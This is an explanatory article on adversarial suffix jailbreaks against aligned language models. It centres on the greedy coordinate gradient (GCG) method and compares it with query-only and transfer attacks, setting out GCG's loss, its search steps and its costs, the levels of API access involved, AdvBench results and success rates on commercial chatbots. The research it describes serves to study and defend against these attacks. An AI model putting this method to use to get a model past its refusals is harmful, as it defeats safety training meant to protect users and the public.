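# Gradient-based suffix attacks on aligned language models, compared with query-only attacks

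## What a suffix attack is and what access it needs

A suffix attack is a way to make an AI language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a short piece of text, the adversarial suffix, which a search program has built piece by piece to make compliance more likely. The suffix may be meaningless to a human reader. Suffix attacks are a type of jailbreak, which is any prompt that gets around a model's safety training. They differ from the early jailbreaks, which people wrote by hand.

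*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that make up the model. Later attacks need only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, its written replies, or a sign that a filter blocked the message. Which of these an attack needs matters a lot to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company controls what it sends back to customers. The method also affects how easily the company can detect an attack. An attacker who searches for a suffix by querying the company's model has to send it many prompts, while one who prepares the suffix on another model may send only one.

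### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each new token depends on everything before it, including the reply so far.

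A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero when the token has probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Logprobs are convenient because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. According to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for OpenAI's programming interface (API), a customer can add a bias to chosen logits before the software picks a token, and can request the logprob of each token in the reply.

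Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse limericks about umbrellas, and a user asks for one. The model processes the developer's standing instructions, then a marker that opens the user's turn, then the request, "Write a limerick about umbrellas", and then a marker that opens the model's turn, where the reply starts. The attacker puts the suffix at the end of the user's turn, straight after the request. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens in their main comparison.

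The search also needs a measure of progress. Zou and colleagues fix a target, the opening that they want the reply to have, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about umbrellas". The loss is then

loss = −log p(target | prompt),

which is the sum of the target tokens' logprobs with the sign reversed. Say that the model at first gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and gives the rest of the target a probability of 0.5 once "Sure" is in place. The loss is about 7.6 (in natural logarithms). If a suffix lifts "Sure" to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to about 1.2. Nearly all of the difficulty in this invented case sits in the first token. The target still repeats the request for a reason: a suffix that merely changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make "Sure" more likely, and the attacker would get a joke.

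For each position in the suffix and each token in the vocabulary, the gradient gives an estimate of how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. That is too many to test individually at every step, but one backward pass through the model gives an estimate for all of them. The estimates are rough because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate these estimates, but only its output probabilities to calculate the loss itself.

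### Why the opening of a reply matters

Late in a model's training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this as fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, that steers the model towards replies people judge safe and towards refusing such requests.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this phase mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then took the base models, which have had no refusal training, and forced each reply to begin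 with a refusal. With the most effective openings they tried, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma, which made the base models nearly as safe as the trained ones.

Conversely, when Qi and colleagues forced the trained models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. They attribute this to the training data, because people who write example replies do not naturally write ones that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because it scores replies that the model generates, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise.

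That evidence comes from small models from 2023 and 2024, but later papers report a similar pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (September 2025) finds that most safety training concentrates on the opening tokens. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In three such models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, an internal signal associated with refusal stayed fairly strong while the model processed a harmful request, then dropped at the first token it generated. Forcing one safety-related token into that position cut the rate of unsafe replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another.

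The opening of the reply may be only part of the explanation, though. Yang and colleagues also trained a special token to maintain the refusal signal at the start of the reply. In their 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the rate of unsafe replies from 35.0% to 0.6% on plain harmful requests, but only from 62.0% to 25.3% under GCG. They suggest this is because jailbreak prompts often act earlier, on the model's internal assessment of whether the request is harmful. There is also evidence that models keep some capacity to refuse later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that reinserts the marker for the model's turn partway through a reply, which triggers refusals that the original opening had bypassed.

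### Levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows and can do. For suffix attacks, what matters is how much information the attacker can get from the target model, the one the attacker wants to comply. At the lowest level of access, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) describes an attack that uses one bit of information per query: whether a safety classifier, a separate model that screens the conversation, flagged it.

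| Access to the target | What the attacker obtains | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box access) | Gradients, and the exact probability of any text | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Gemma; for a closed model, its developer |
| Token probabilities (score access, or grey-box) | Logprobs for some tokens, without gradients | API customers, where the provider returns logprobs |
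| Text replies (text-only access) | The written reply | Chat users; API customers where the provider returns no logprobs, as with the Claude models that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked |
| Flagged or not flagged | One yes/no signal per query, which Davies and colleagues found can be enough | Anyone whose messages pass through a filter that visibly blocks them |

A query-only attack uses the access described in one of the table's lower three rows. It builds its prompt by querying the target and uses neither gradients nor a substitute model. An attacker who has a substitute, known as a surrogate model, may need none of the table's levels of access to the target. The attacker can download an open model, which gives white-box access to it, and optimise a suffix on that model. The suffix may then transfer, meaning it works on a closed target that the attacker has never queried.

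OpenAI has been restricting the access described in the second row. According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024), the company stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the customer's own prompt around September 2023, and closed off an indirect route to similar information in March 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the second change made attacks that relied on that route ineffective, but Hayase and colleagues say an attacker could still infer the values as of May 2024, at a much higher cost. OpenAI restricts newer models further. According to its *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns logprobs only with its reasoning step switched off, and the original GPT-5 models return an error if the user requests them. These restrictions don't affect open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can compute every probability.

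Some interfaces have also offered a control that fits none of the four rows. In 2024 Anthropic's API let customers write the start of the model's reply, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used this against most of the Claude models they tested, without needing to optimise a suffix. Exposure therefore depends on the inputs a provider accepts as well as the output it returns.

### AdvBench and its two tests

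Zou and colleagues introduced AdvBench to give researchers a common set of requests for measuring these attacks. It contains two tests. In the first, the attacker has to make the model output an exact string, one of 500 harmful texts between 3 and 44 tokens long. In the second, the attacker has to make the model attempt one of 500 harmful behaviours, each phrased as an instruction, and any reasonable attempt counts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which an attack succeeds. A computer can check whether a string matches, but a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model has to judge whether a reply attempts the behaviour, and researchers disagree about which judge to trust.

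The exact-string test, which measures control over the output, is harder in principle because a single wrong token counts as failure. If an attack gives each token of the target a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of about 73% at 3 tokens, 19% at the average length of 16 and 1% at 44. The behaviour test measures whether the model stops refusing. It accepts many replies, and after a compliant opening the model tends to supply one of them without further help from the attacker.

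The measurements mostly support this. AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided search that Zou and colleagues ran for comparison, produced 25% of the strings but 95% of the behaviours on the open model Vicuna-7B, and 3% and 45% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG narrowed the gap on Vicuna, producing 88% of the strings and 99% of the behaviours. On Llama-2 its rates were nearly equal, at 57% of strings and 56% of behaviours, when each case was optimised separately. This is less surprising given the different set-ups. For strings, the optimised tokens were the user's entire message, whereas for behaviours they followed a harmful request that the model was trained to refuse.

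Hayase and colleagues found a much larger difference. They adapted AutoDAN, an attack designed to get past refusals, to the string test and ran it on Vicuna-7B. One variant produced 1 of 574 strings and the other produced none. They ran AutoDAN at its default settings, which allowed roughly a quarter of the iterations their own attack received. The comparison therefore favors their method somewhat, but a longer run would have had to close a very large gap. Suffixes transferred from a surrogate model never succeeded on any of the four model pairs they tried. Against a version of GPT-3.5, their own attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings of 20 tokens or fewer, and its success rate fell steeply for longer strings, as expected.

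### Four views of how much access is enough

GCG succeeded by using gradients to shortlist token swaps, whereas earlier automatic searches had mostly failed against models with refusal training. But access to gradients clearly isn't sufficient, because PEZ and GBDA, two of the methods that Zou and colleagues beat, also use them, and neither elicited a single exact target string. Hayase and colleagues go further and call the gradient a rather weak signal.

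The same 2023 paper is also the main support for a second view, that attackers don't need access to the target because suffixes transfer between models. Suffixes optimised on small open models worked on several commercial chatbots, though the best success rate on Claude 2 was only 2.1%. Hayase and colleagues object that transfer depends on a good surrogate and cannot force a specific string. They argue that access to token probabilities is enough, because an attacker who can compute the loss from them can search by trial and error. Andriushchenko and colleagues agree, and report success on all 50 of their test requests against a range of models. However, they combined the search with a carefully hand-written prompt, which worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any suffix, so the perfect scores don't isolate the contribution of token probabilities.

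On the least demanding view, an attacker needs only the model's text replies. Some attacks have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the one-bit attack by Davies and colleagues does not need even the text. These results concern behaviours and filters, and Hayase and colleagues maintain that the rewriting attacks cannot make a model emit an exact string. If they are right, the access an attacker needs depends on which of AdvBench's two tests the attacker is trying to pass.

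## The case for gradients: greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues built GCG from techniques that other researchers had published over the previous six years. Most of those researchers were trying to fool a text classifier, find out what a model knew, or recover a prompt for an image generator, and were not studying refusals. Many worked on models far smaller than a modern chatbot.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

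The central trick comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. *HotFlip* ran the classifier once forwards and once backwards, and used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible one-letter change, instead of testing each change separately. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier move an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When one change wasn't enough, *HotFlip* kept the ten most promising sets of edits at each stage and built on those. With edits limited to 10% of an article's characters, this fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only high-confidence errors.

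Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the idea from one input to many. They searched for a short string, or "trigger", that would cause the same error whatever text they attached it to. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so a swap had to help on the batch as a whole. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also pointed out that a universal trigger is more dangerous than an ordinary adversarial input because, once someone has found one, other people can use it without access to the model's internals.

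Like both of these groups, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) worked with models that don't refuse requests. In *AutoPrompt*, they tested what a language model had learned before any fine-tuning by searching for extra words that would make it fill in a blank correctly. Their program used the gradient only to shortlist replacements for one position, then ran the model on every entry in the shortlist and kept the one that scored best. The words it found looked like nonsense, but with them the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training. GCG keeps this two-step method, using the gradient for a quick estimate and then running the model for an exact check.

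### Why discrete tokens make the search hard

Image classifiers are easier to attack with gradients than language models are. A pixel is a number, so gradient descent can change it slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, compute the gradient again and take another step. An attacker can't change a token slightly, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "umbrella" to "parasol". The attacker has to replace the whole token or keep it, but the gradient describes only how the loss changes very close to the current token.

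Trying every suffix is out of the question. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 of them.

Inside the model, however, text becomes continuous. The first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and everything after that layer responds smoothly to small changes in those numbers. Someone with the weights can therefore run ordinary gradient descent on the embeddings. Zou and colleagues report, anecdotally, that attacking a model this way is fairly trivial. But the result, known as a soft prompt, usually corresponds to no actual text, and a chat window accepts only text. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that rounding each embedding to the nearest real token badly damages a soft prompt that worked well before.

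Wen and colleagues designed a method called PEZ to get around this. PEZ maintains a set of continuous vectors. At each step it finds the real tokens nearest to them, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies the update to the continuous vectors. The text changes once small updates have moved a vector closer to a different token. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) had earlier introduced GBDA in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. GBDA optimises a table of probabilities with a row for each position and a column for each token. During the search, the model receives a blend of embeddings weighted by noisy samples from the table, so its input can change smoothly. The noise and a temperature setting push the blends towards single tokens, and at the end the program draws real tokens from the table. GBDA reduced the accuracy of classifiers to below 10% in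 almost every case tested.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) went back to swapping whole tokens, as AutoPrompt does, and tried to improve the shortlist. The gradient estimate's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate the further the new token lies from the point where the program computed the gradient. The paper's method, ARCA, addresses this by averaging gradients computed at several randomly chosen tokens. It then calculates the exact score of the best candidates. On two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, ARCA found more examples of the target behaviours than GBDA or AutoPrompt did.

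### The failures that Carlini and colleagues reported

By mid-2023, there were several automatic methods but no good evidence that any of them worked on a chatbot with safety training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two of these methods, ARCA and GBDA. They took harmless conversations, let each attack choose up to 30 tokens in the user's message, and counted the attack as successful if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The models were GPT-2, which is not a chatbot; LLaMA, which was trained to chat but with no attempt at alignment; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic output.

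With the attack's tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1%. Carlini and colleagues saw that the low rates on Vicuna could mean either that its fine-tuning had made it robust or that the attacks were weak, and they devised a test to tell the two explanations apart.

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tested two earlier attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on problems known to have solutions. It first used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 output a very improbable token, one with a probability of about one in a million. It then ran both attacks over the same search space, counting any prompt that worked as a success. ARCA succeeded on 11.1% of these cases and GBDA on 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Both attacks failed on most of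 the solvable cases on an old model with no safety training, so their failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that Vicuna is robust.

The toxicity results are consistent with this. When the attack's tokens came before the user's question instead of after it, ARCA succeeded in only 2% of cases on LLaMA, compared with 6% on Vicuna. LLaMA had no alignment training that could explain the low figure. Controlling a reply from a distance seems hard in itself, and a chat format always adds some distance because the software inserts a marker between the user's last token and the start of the reply.

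Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, where small continuous changes are possible, and succeeded every time. An image reaches the language model as a series of embeddings, so this showed that some inputs produce the forbidden output, but not whether real tokens could have the same effect. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the GCG paper, which introduced such an attack later that year.

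### What GCG minimises

GCG reduces the loss introduced earlier, minus the log probability of the affirmative opening. This loss is a substitute for the attacker's real goal, a compliant reply, and is much easier to work with. To measure compliance directly, the program would have to generate a reply one token at a time and then have it judged, and it could not easily calculate a gradient through all those separate token choices. Because the opening is fixed, the program can feed it into the model together with the prompt and get the probability of every token in the opening from a single forward pass. Carlini and colleagues used the same substitute, having found that a model which starts with harmful output tends to continue without further intervention.

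Zou and colleagues considered optimising the suffix for a complete answer but chose an affirmative opening instead. A request has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker writes may be fairly unlikely for the model being attacked. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas an opening such as "Sure, here is a limerick about umbrellas" is easily changed to "Sure, here is a recipe for soup". This makes it possible to optimise one suffix for many requests.

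Jones and colleagues note that if the whole target has a probability of at least 0.5, a model that always picks its most likely token is certain to produce it, because each token in the target must then also have a probability of at least 0.5. A target probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of about 0.69. Attacks often succeed at higher losses, since a token can be the most likely choice with a probability well below 0.5. Even a very low loss guarantees only the opening of the response, and the model may still change course afterwards.

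### The linear estimate

To decide which tokens to try, GCG needs a rough estimate of how the loss would change if one token replaced another. The token at a given position can be represented as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding table to get the token's embedding. The multiplication also works with fractional entries such as 0.9 and 0.1, even though no text corresponds to them, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry. The derivative for token v is written g_v.

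Replacing token a with token b reduces entry a from 1 to 0 and increases entry b from 0 to 1. To a first approximation, each change affects the loss L by its size multiplied by its derivative:

L(after) − L(before) ≈ (−1) × g_a + (+1) × g_b = g_b − g_a.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same expression for letters, but they looked for the largest positive value because they wanted to increase a classifier's loss, while GCG looks for the most negative value. At any position, g_a is the same for every candidate, so GCG can rank the candidates by g_b alone.

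The calculation takes little compute because the backward pass already provides the gradient with respect to the embedding at each position. Multiplying that gradient by the embedding table gives g_v for the whole vocabulary. Shin and colleagues say that ranking all the candidates for a position takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. The ranking is only approximate, because the gradient estimates the effect of small changes and swapping a whole token is not a small change.

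### One step of the search

Suppose the attacker has a 20-token suffix after the request for a limerick about umbrellas. One step of GCG goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Create a batch of B candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one swap, at a position chosen at random, using a token chosen at random from that position's shortlist.
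4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from it.

The random draw in the third item ignores the order of the shortlist, so the last token is as likely to be drawn as the first. This loses less than one might expect because the estimates are so rough. It also means the program never has to compare estimates between positions.

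In the published pseudocode, the best candidate in the batch replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's. The loss can therefore rise between steps, which may help the search escape a local minimum. When Zou and colleagues prepared suffixes for use on other models, they took the one with the lowest loss from each run.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in which positions it considers at each step. AutoPrompt first picks one position and considers only swaps there, so the step achieves little if none of those swaps helps much. GCG considers swaps at all positions and keeps the best one it finds. Zou and colleagues describe this as a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

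### A worked example

In an invented example, the suffix currently gives the umbrella opening a loss of 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%. The batch of candidates includes swap A, at position 3, and swap B, at position 11. For swap A, the gradient entry is 0.3 for the current token and −0.9 for the new one, so the formula gives a predicted change in loss of −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2. For swap B, the entries are 0.1 and −0.7, so the predicted change is −0.8. The program then runs the model on both.

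| Suffix | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Actual probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | – | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| With swap A | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| With swap B | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.5% |

A search that relied on the estimates alone, as HotFlip does in its basic form, would choose swap A and gain 0.1. GCG evaluates both swaps exactly and keeps swap B, which gains 0.9, slightly more than predicted. The estimates were still useful for producing a shortlist that included both swaps and left out more than 99% of the alternatives, but they weren't accurate enough to choose between the two. Zou and colleagues see HotFlip's reliance on estimates alone as the weakness that AutoPrompt corrected.

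After making swap B, the program has to compute the gradient again because the old estimates were for the previous suffix. Swap A might now be excellent or useless. Four swaps as good as B would lower the loss to 0.4 and raise the probability to 67%, but real searches don't keep improving that quickly. On Vicuna, Zou and colleagues found that GCG reached a fairly low loss quickly and then improved gradually for the rest of the run.

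### What a run costs

For their main comparison, Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, shortlists of 256, batches of 512 and 500 steps. One run of GCG therefore computes the exact loss for 512 × 500 = 256,000 candidates, each with a forward pass through the model. These passes account for nearly all of the computation, since the gradients add only 500 forward and backward passes.

The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps at each step, so GCG uses the gradient to discard 99.2% of swaps before testing any. It then samples a tenth of the remainder for its batch. Testing all 640,000 at every step would take 320 million evaluations over 500 steps, 1,250 times as many as GCG makes.

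A quarter of a million forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model is a lot of computation for one suffix, but it is feasible. The candidates within a step are independent, so the attacker can process many at a time. The attacker also has the weights and can run the whole search on their own hardware, where no provider can count or stop the attempts.

The settings also affect how fair the comparison with AutoPrompt is. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same batch size and shortlist length, and so the same number of forward passes. But AutoPrompt considers only one position at a time, so its shortlist has at most 256 different swaps. If Zou and colleagues ran it exactly as they describe, at least half of each batch of 512 must have been repeats. GCG, drawing from 5,120 swaps, would rarely have tested the same one twice. Some of its advantage may come from wasting fewer evaluations,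 although one could equally call this a benefit of considering all positions.

PEZ and GBDA were given less computation than GCG. Zou and colleagues ran each method from 16 random starting points for 500 steps and kept the best result. If each start used one gradient per step, each method computed 8,000 gradients. Counting a forward and backward pass as about three forward passes, that is around a tenth of the computation GCG used. More computation might have helped them a little, but it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since both were far from succeeding and GBDA had done poorly when Carlini and colleagues tested it on problems with known solutions.

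### One suffix for many requests

So far the suffix has served a single request. To make a universal suffix, one that works for many different requests, Zou and colleagues give each training request its own affirmative opening and its own loss, and minimise the sum:

L₁(suffix) + L₂(suffix) + … + Lₘ(suffix).

The steps are the same as before, with two additions. The program limits the size of each request's gradient, so that one difficult request can't dominate the total, and adds the gradients together before it makes the shortlists. It then evaluates each candidate on all the requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

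The program optimises the suffix for the first request until it works, then adds the second and continues until the suffix works for both, and so on. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for all the requests from the start. A plausible reason is that a random-looking suffix has no useful effect on any request, so the combined gradient gives little guidance at first, while a suffix that already works for one request is a better starting point for the next.

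"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" used 25 requests. Once the search includes all 25, each step takes 512 × 25 = 12,800 forward passes, so 500 such steps would take 6.4 million, as many as 25 separate runs. In practice the total is lower because the search adds requests gradually. The resulting suffix may also work on requests that weren't in the search, without further optimization.

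The same method can combine losses from several models if they share a tokenizer, because their gradient entries then refer to the same vocabulary and can be summed. Attacks that operate on embeddings can't do this, because each model has its own embeddings. Zou and colleagues combined losses to make suffixes that would transfer to closed models.

### Results on two open models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt on both of the AdvBench tests. For single targets they used the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours. For the universal attack they optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others. AutoPrompt and the other two methods used the same universal procedure as GCG, so only the search algorithm differed. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

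| Model and method | Exact strings | Single behaviours | Universal: 25 training behaviours | Universal: 100 new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
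| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

These figures are now of historical interest, since both models date from 2023 and are small, and Vicuna in particular offered little resistance. (In one place the paper's text gives 55% for exact strings on Llama-2, while its table gives 57%.) But they settled the question Carlini and colleagues had left open, by showing that a program can find real tokens that make a model with safety training comply.

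In tests by Zou and colleagues, AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, did nearly as well as GCG on Vicuna's behaviours and equalled it on new requests. GCG's advantage appears when the task is harder, either because the attacker needs an exact string or because the model is Llama-2. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous values and then convert them into tokens, failed in almost every test. Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA, although it was the stronger of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had tested.

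On Llama-2, a single universal GCG suffix surprisingly succeeded on 84% of new behaviours, while suffixes made for one behaviour each succeeded on only 56%. Chance may partly explain this, since the universal figure depends on one suffix from one run. It's also possible that a suffix made for one request can raise the probability of its particular opening without otherwise weakening the model's tendency to refuse, so the reply begins with "Sure" but doesn't fulfil the request. A suffix that has to produce 25 different openings can't rely on a quirk of one of them. However, AutoPrompt did worse in the universal setting.

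Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, independently ran GCG on the exact-string test with 20 tokens and 1,000 steps. (This is James Zou; the first author of the GCG paper is Andy Zou.) They succeeded on 81% of 200 AdvBench strings with Vicuna-7B and 55% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. These rates are close to the original 88% and 57%, but they used twice as many steps.

They also tried harmless targets, which makes their study especially useful for interpreting the string results.

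| Source of the target text | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful strings) | 81% | 55% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 66% | 40% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% |
| Corporate e-mails | 35% | 20% |

The AdvBench row has the highest rates, although it should have the lowest if refusal training made harmful text harder to force out of a model. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that alignment may have little effect on inputs so unlike ordinary language. But the sets of text differ in other ways too, and Cherepanova and Zou found that the sets that were easier to produce tended to contain more predictable text. So the comparison doesn't show that harmful content is easier to produce as such. It does suggest that the exact-string test measures how well an attacker can steer a model in general and is a weak test of safety training.

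Success depended heavily on the length of the target. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%. The researchers suggest that the optimised prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model responds increasingly to its own output. That would seriously limit someone who needs an exact string, but would hardly affect someone who needs only an affirmative opening. Giving the search 30 tokens to optimise instead of 20 raised success on the Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

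However, the prompts were fragile. Removing a single token reduced the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation reduced it to below 3%. GCG optimises one exact sequence, and its loss doesn't measure whether a suffix still works after small changes.

### The case that Zou and colleagues make

Zou and colleagues attribute the attack's success to combining three elements that already existed in similar forms: an affirmative opening as the target, a search that uses gradients to propose swaps and exact losses to choose among them, and optimisation over many requests and several models. They call GCG a simple extension of AutoPrompt and think it could be improved further, for example by letting ARCA consider all positions.

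"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that the habits of earlier research partly explain why nobody had combined these available techniques before. People who attacked text classifiers had to keep the altered text close to the original. If a positive review no longer reads as positive after the changes, calling it negative doesn't show that the classifier failed. Meaningless text was therefore of no interest. That restriction doesn't apply to chatbots. No string, however strange, should make the model provide harmful instructions, so the attacker can use any string.

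Developers had mostly trained models to withstand manipulative prompts written by hand. Zou and colleagues suspect that automated attacks, which are faster and more effective, may make many existing safeguards inadequate. They point to image recognition, where a decade of research has not eliminated adversarial inputs. Hardly anyone uses the best defences there, because they are resource-intensive, reduce the model's accuracy on normal inputs and usually protect against only a narrow class of attacks. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend considering alternatives to training a capable model first and trying to repair its behaviour afterwards.

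The precedent is suggestive, but the white-box experiments by Zou and colleagues can't establish that much. They tested two models whose developers had not trained them against this kind of attack, and they leave open whether such training would work, or whether a larger amount of ordinary safety training might solve part of the problem. The method has lasted, though. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) still describes GCG as a standard benchmark for the safety of language models, with essentially the same loss and search loop as the 2023 version.

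Zou and colleagues say that a greedy search that tests every possible swap also typically performs well, but takes too much computing time. If so, the gradient reduces the number of swaps the attacker has to test, but a successful suffix can be found without it. How much testing it saves in practice depends on how much better its shortlists are than random ones. The paper's experiments don't measure this, because all four methods they compare use gradients.

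## The case for transfer: reusing a suffix on a closed model

The case for transfer is that an attacker only needs to be able to send the target a message. The attacker runs GCG on one or more open surrogate models, then sends the resulting suffix to the closed model once, so withholding the closed model's weights and logprobs does not prevent the attack.

### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes to test the idea. They ran GCG twice, from different random seeds, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna together. For the third suffix they added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Each run used 25 requests and lasted 500 steps. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests, against five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the success rates, in per cent:

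| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request, plus an instruction to open with "Sure" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix from Vicuna (the better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
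| Ensemble: success if any of the above suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row, which people usually quote, reports an ensemble that tries the three suffixes and the joined version in turn, so it can take four messages per request. For every model, a single short suffix succeeded on fewer than half of the requests. Joining the suffixes takes only one message and worked well on GPT-3.5, but it did worse than a single suffix on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and returned a request for clarification.

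The success criterion for the PaLM-2 column is even more lenient. Zou and colleagues used randomised settings for that model, collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 66.0% success rate therefore allows up to 32 replies per request.

The paper's text gives other figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The table is better to cite because it shows which method produced each number.

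Even so, the results are impressive for 2023. A single suffix, made without querying GPT-4, raised the success rate on that model by 26.5 percentage points over the plain request. Claude 2 is the exception, with a success rate of 2.1%, or about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues did get Claude 2 to comply in one of their published examples by playing a word game with it before sending the request and suffix, but that attack was partly manual.

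### What makes a suffix transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT results made their attack look more transferable than it was. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, making it roughly a distilled copy (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one). Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If this explanation is right, Claude 2 may have resisted the attack mainly because nobody had attacked a close imitation of it.

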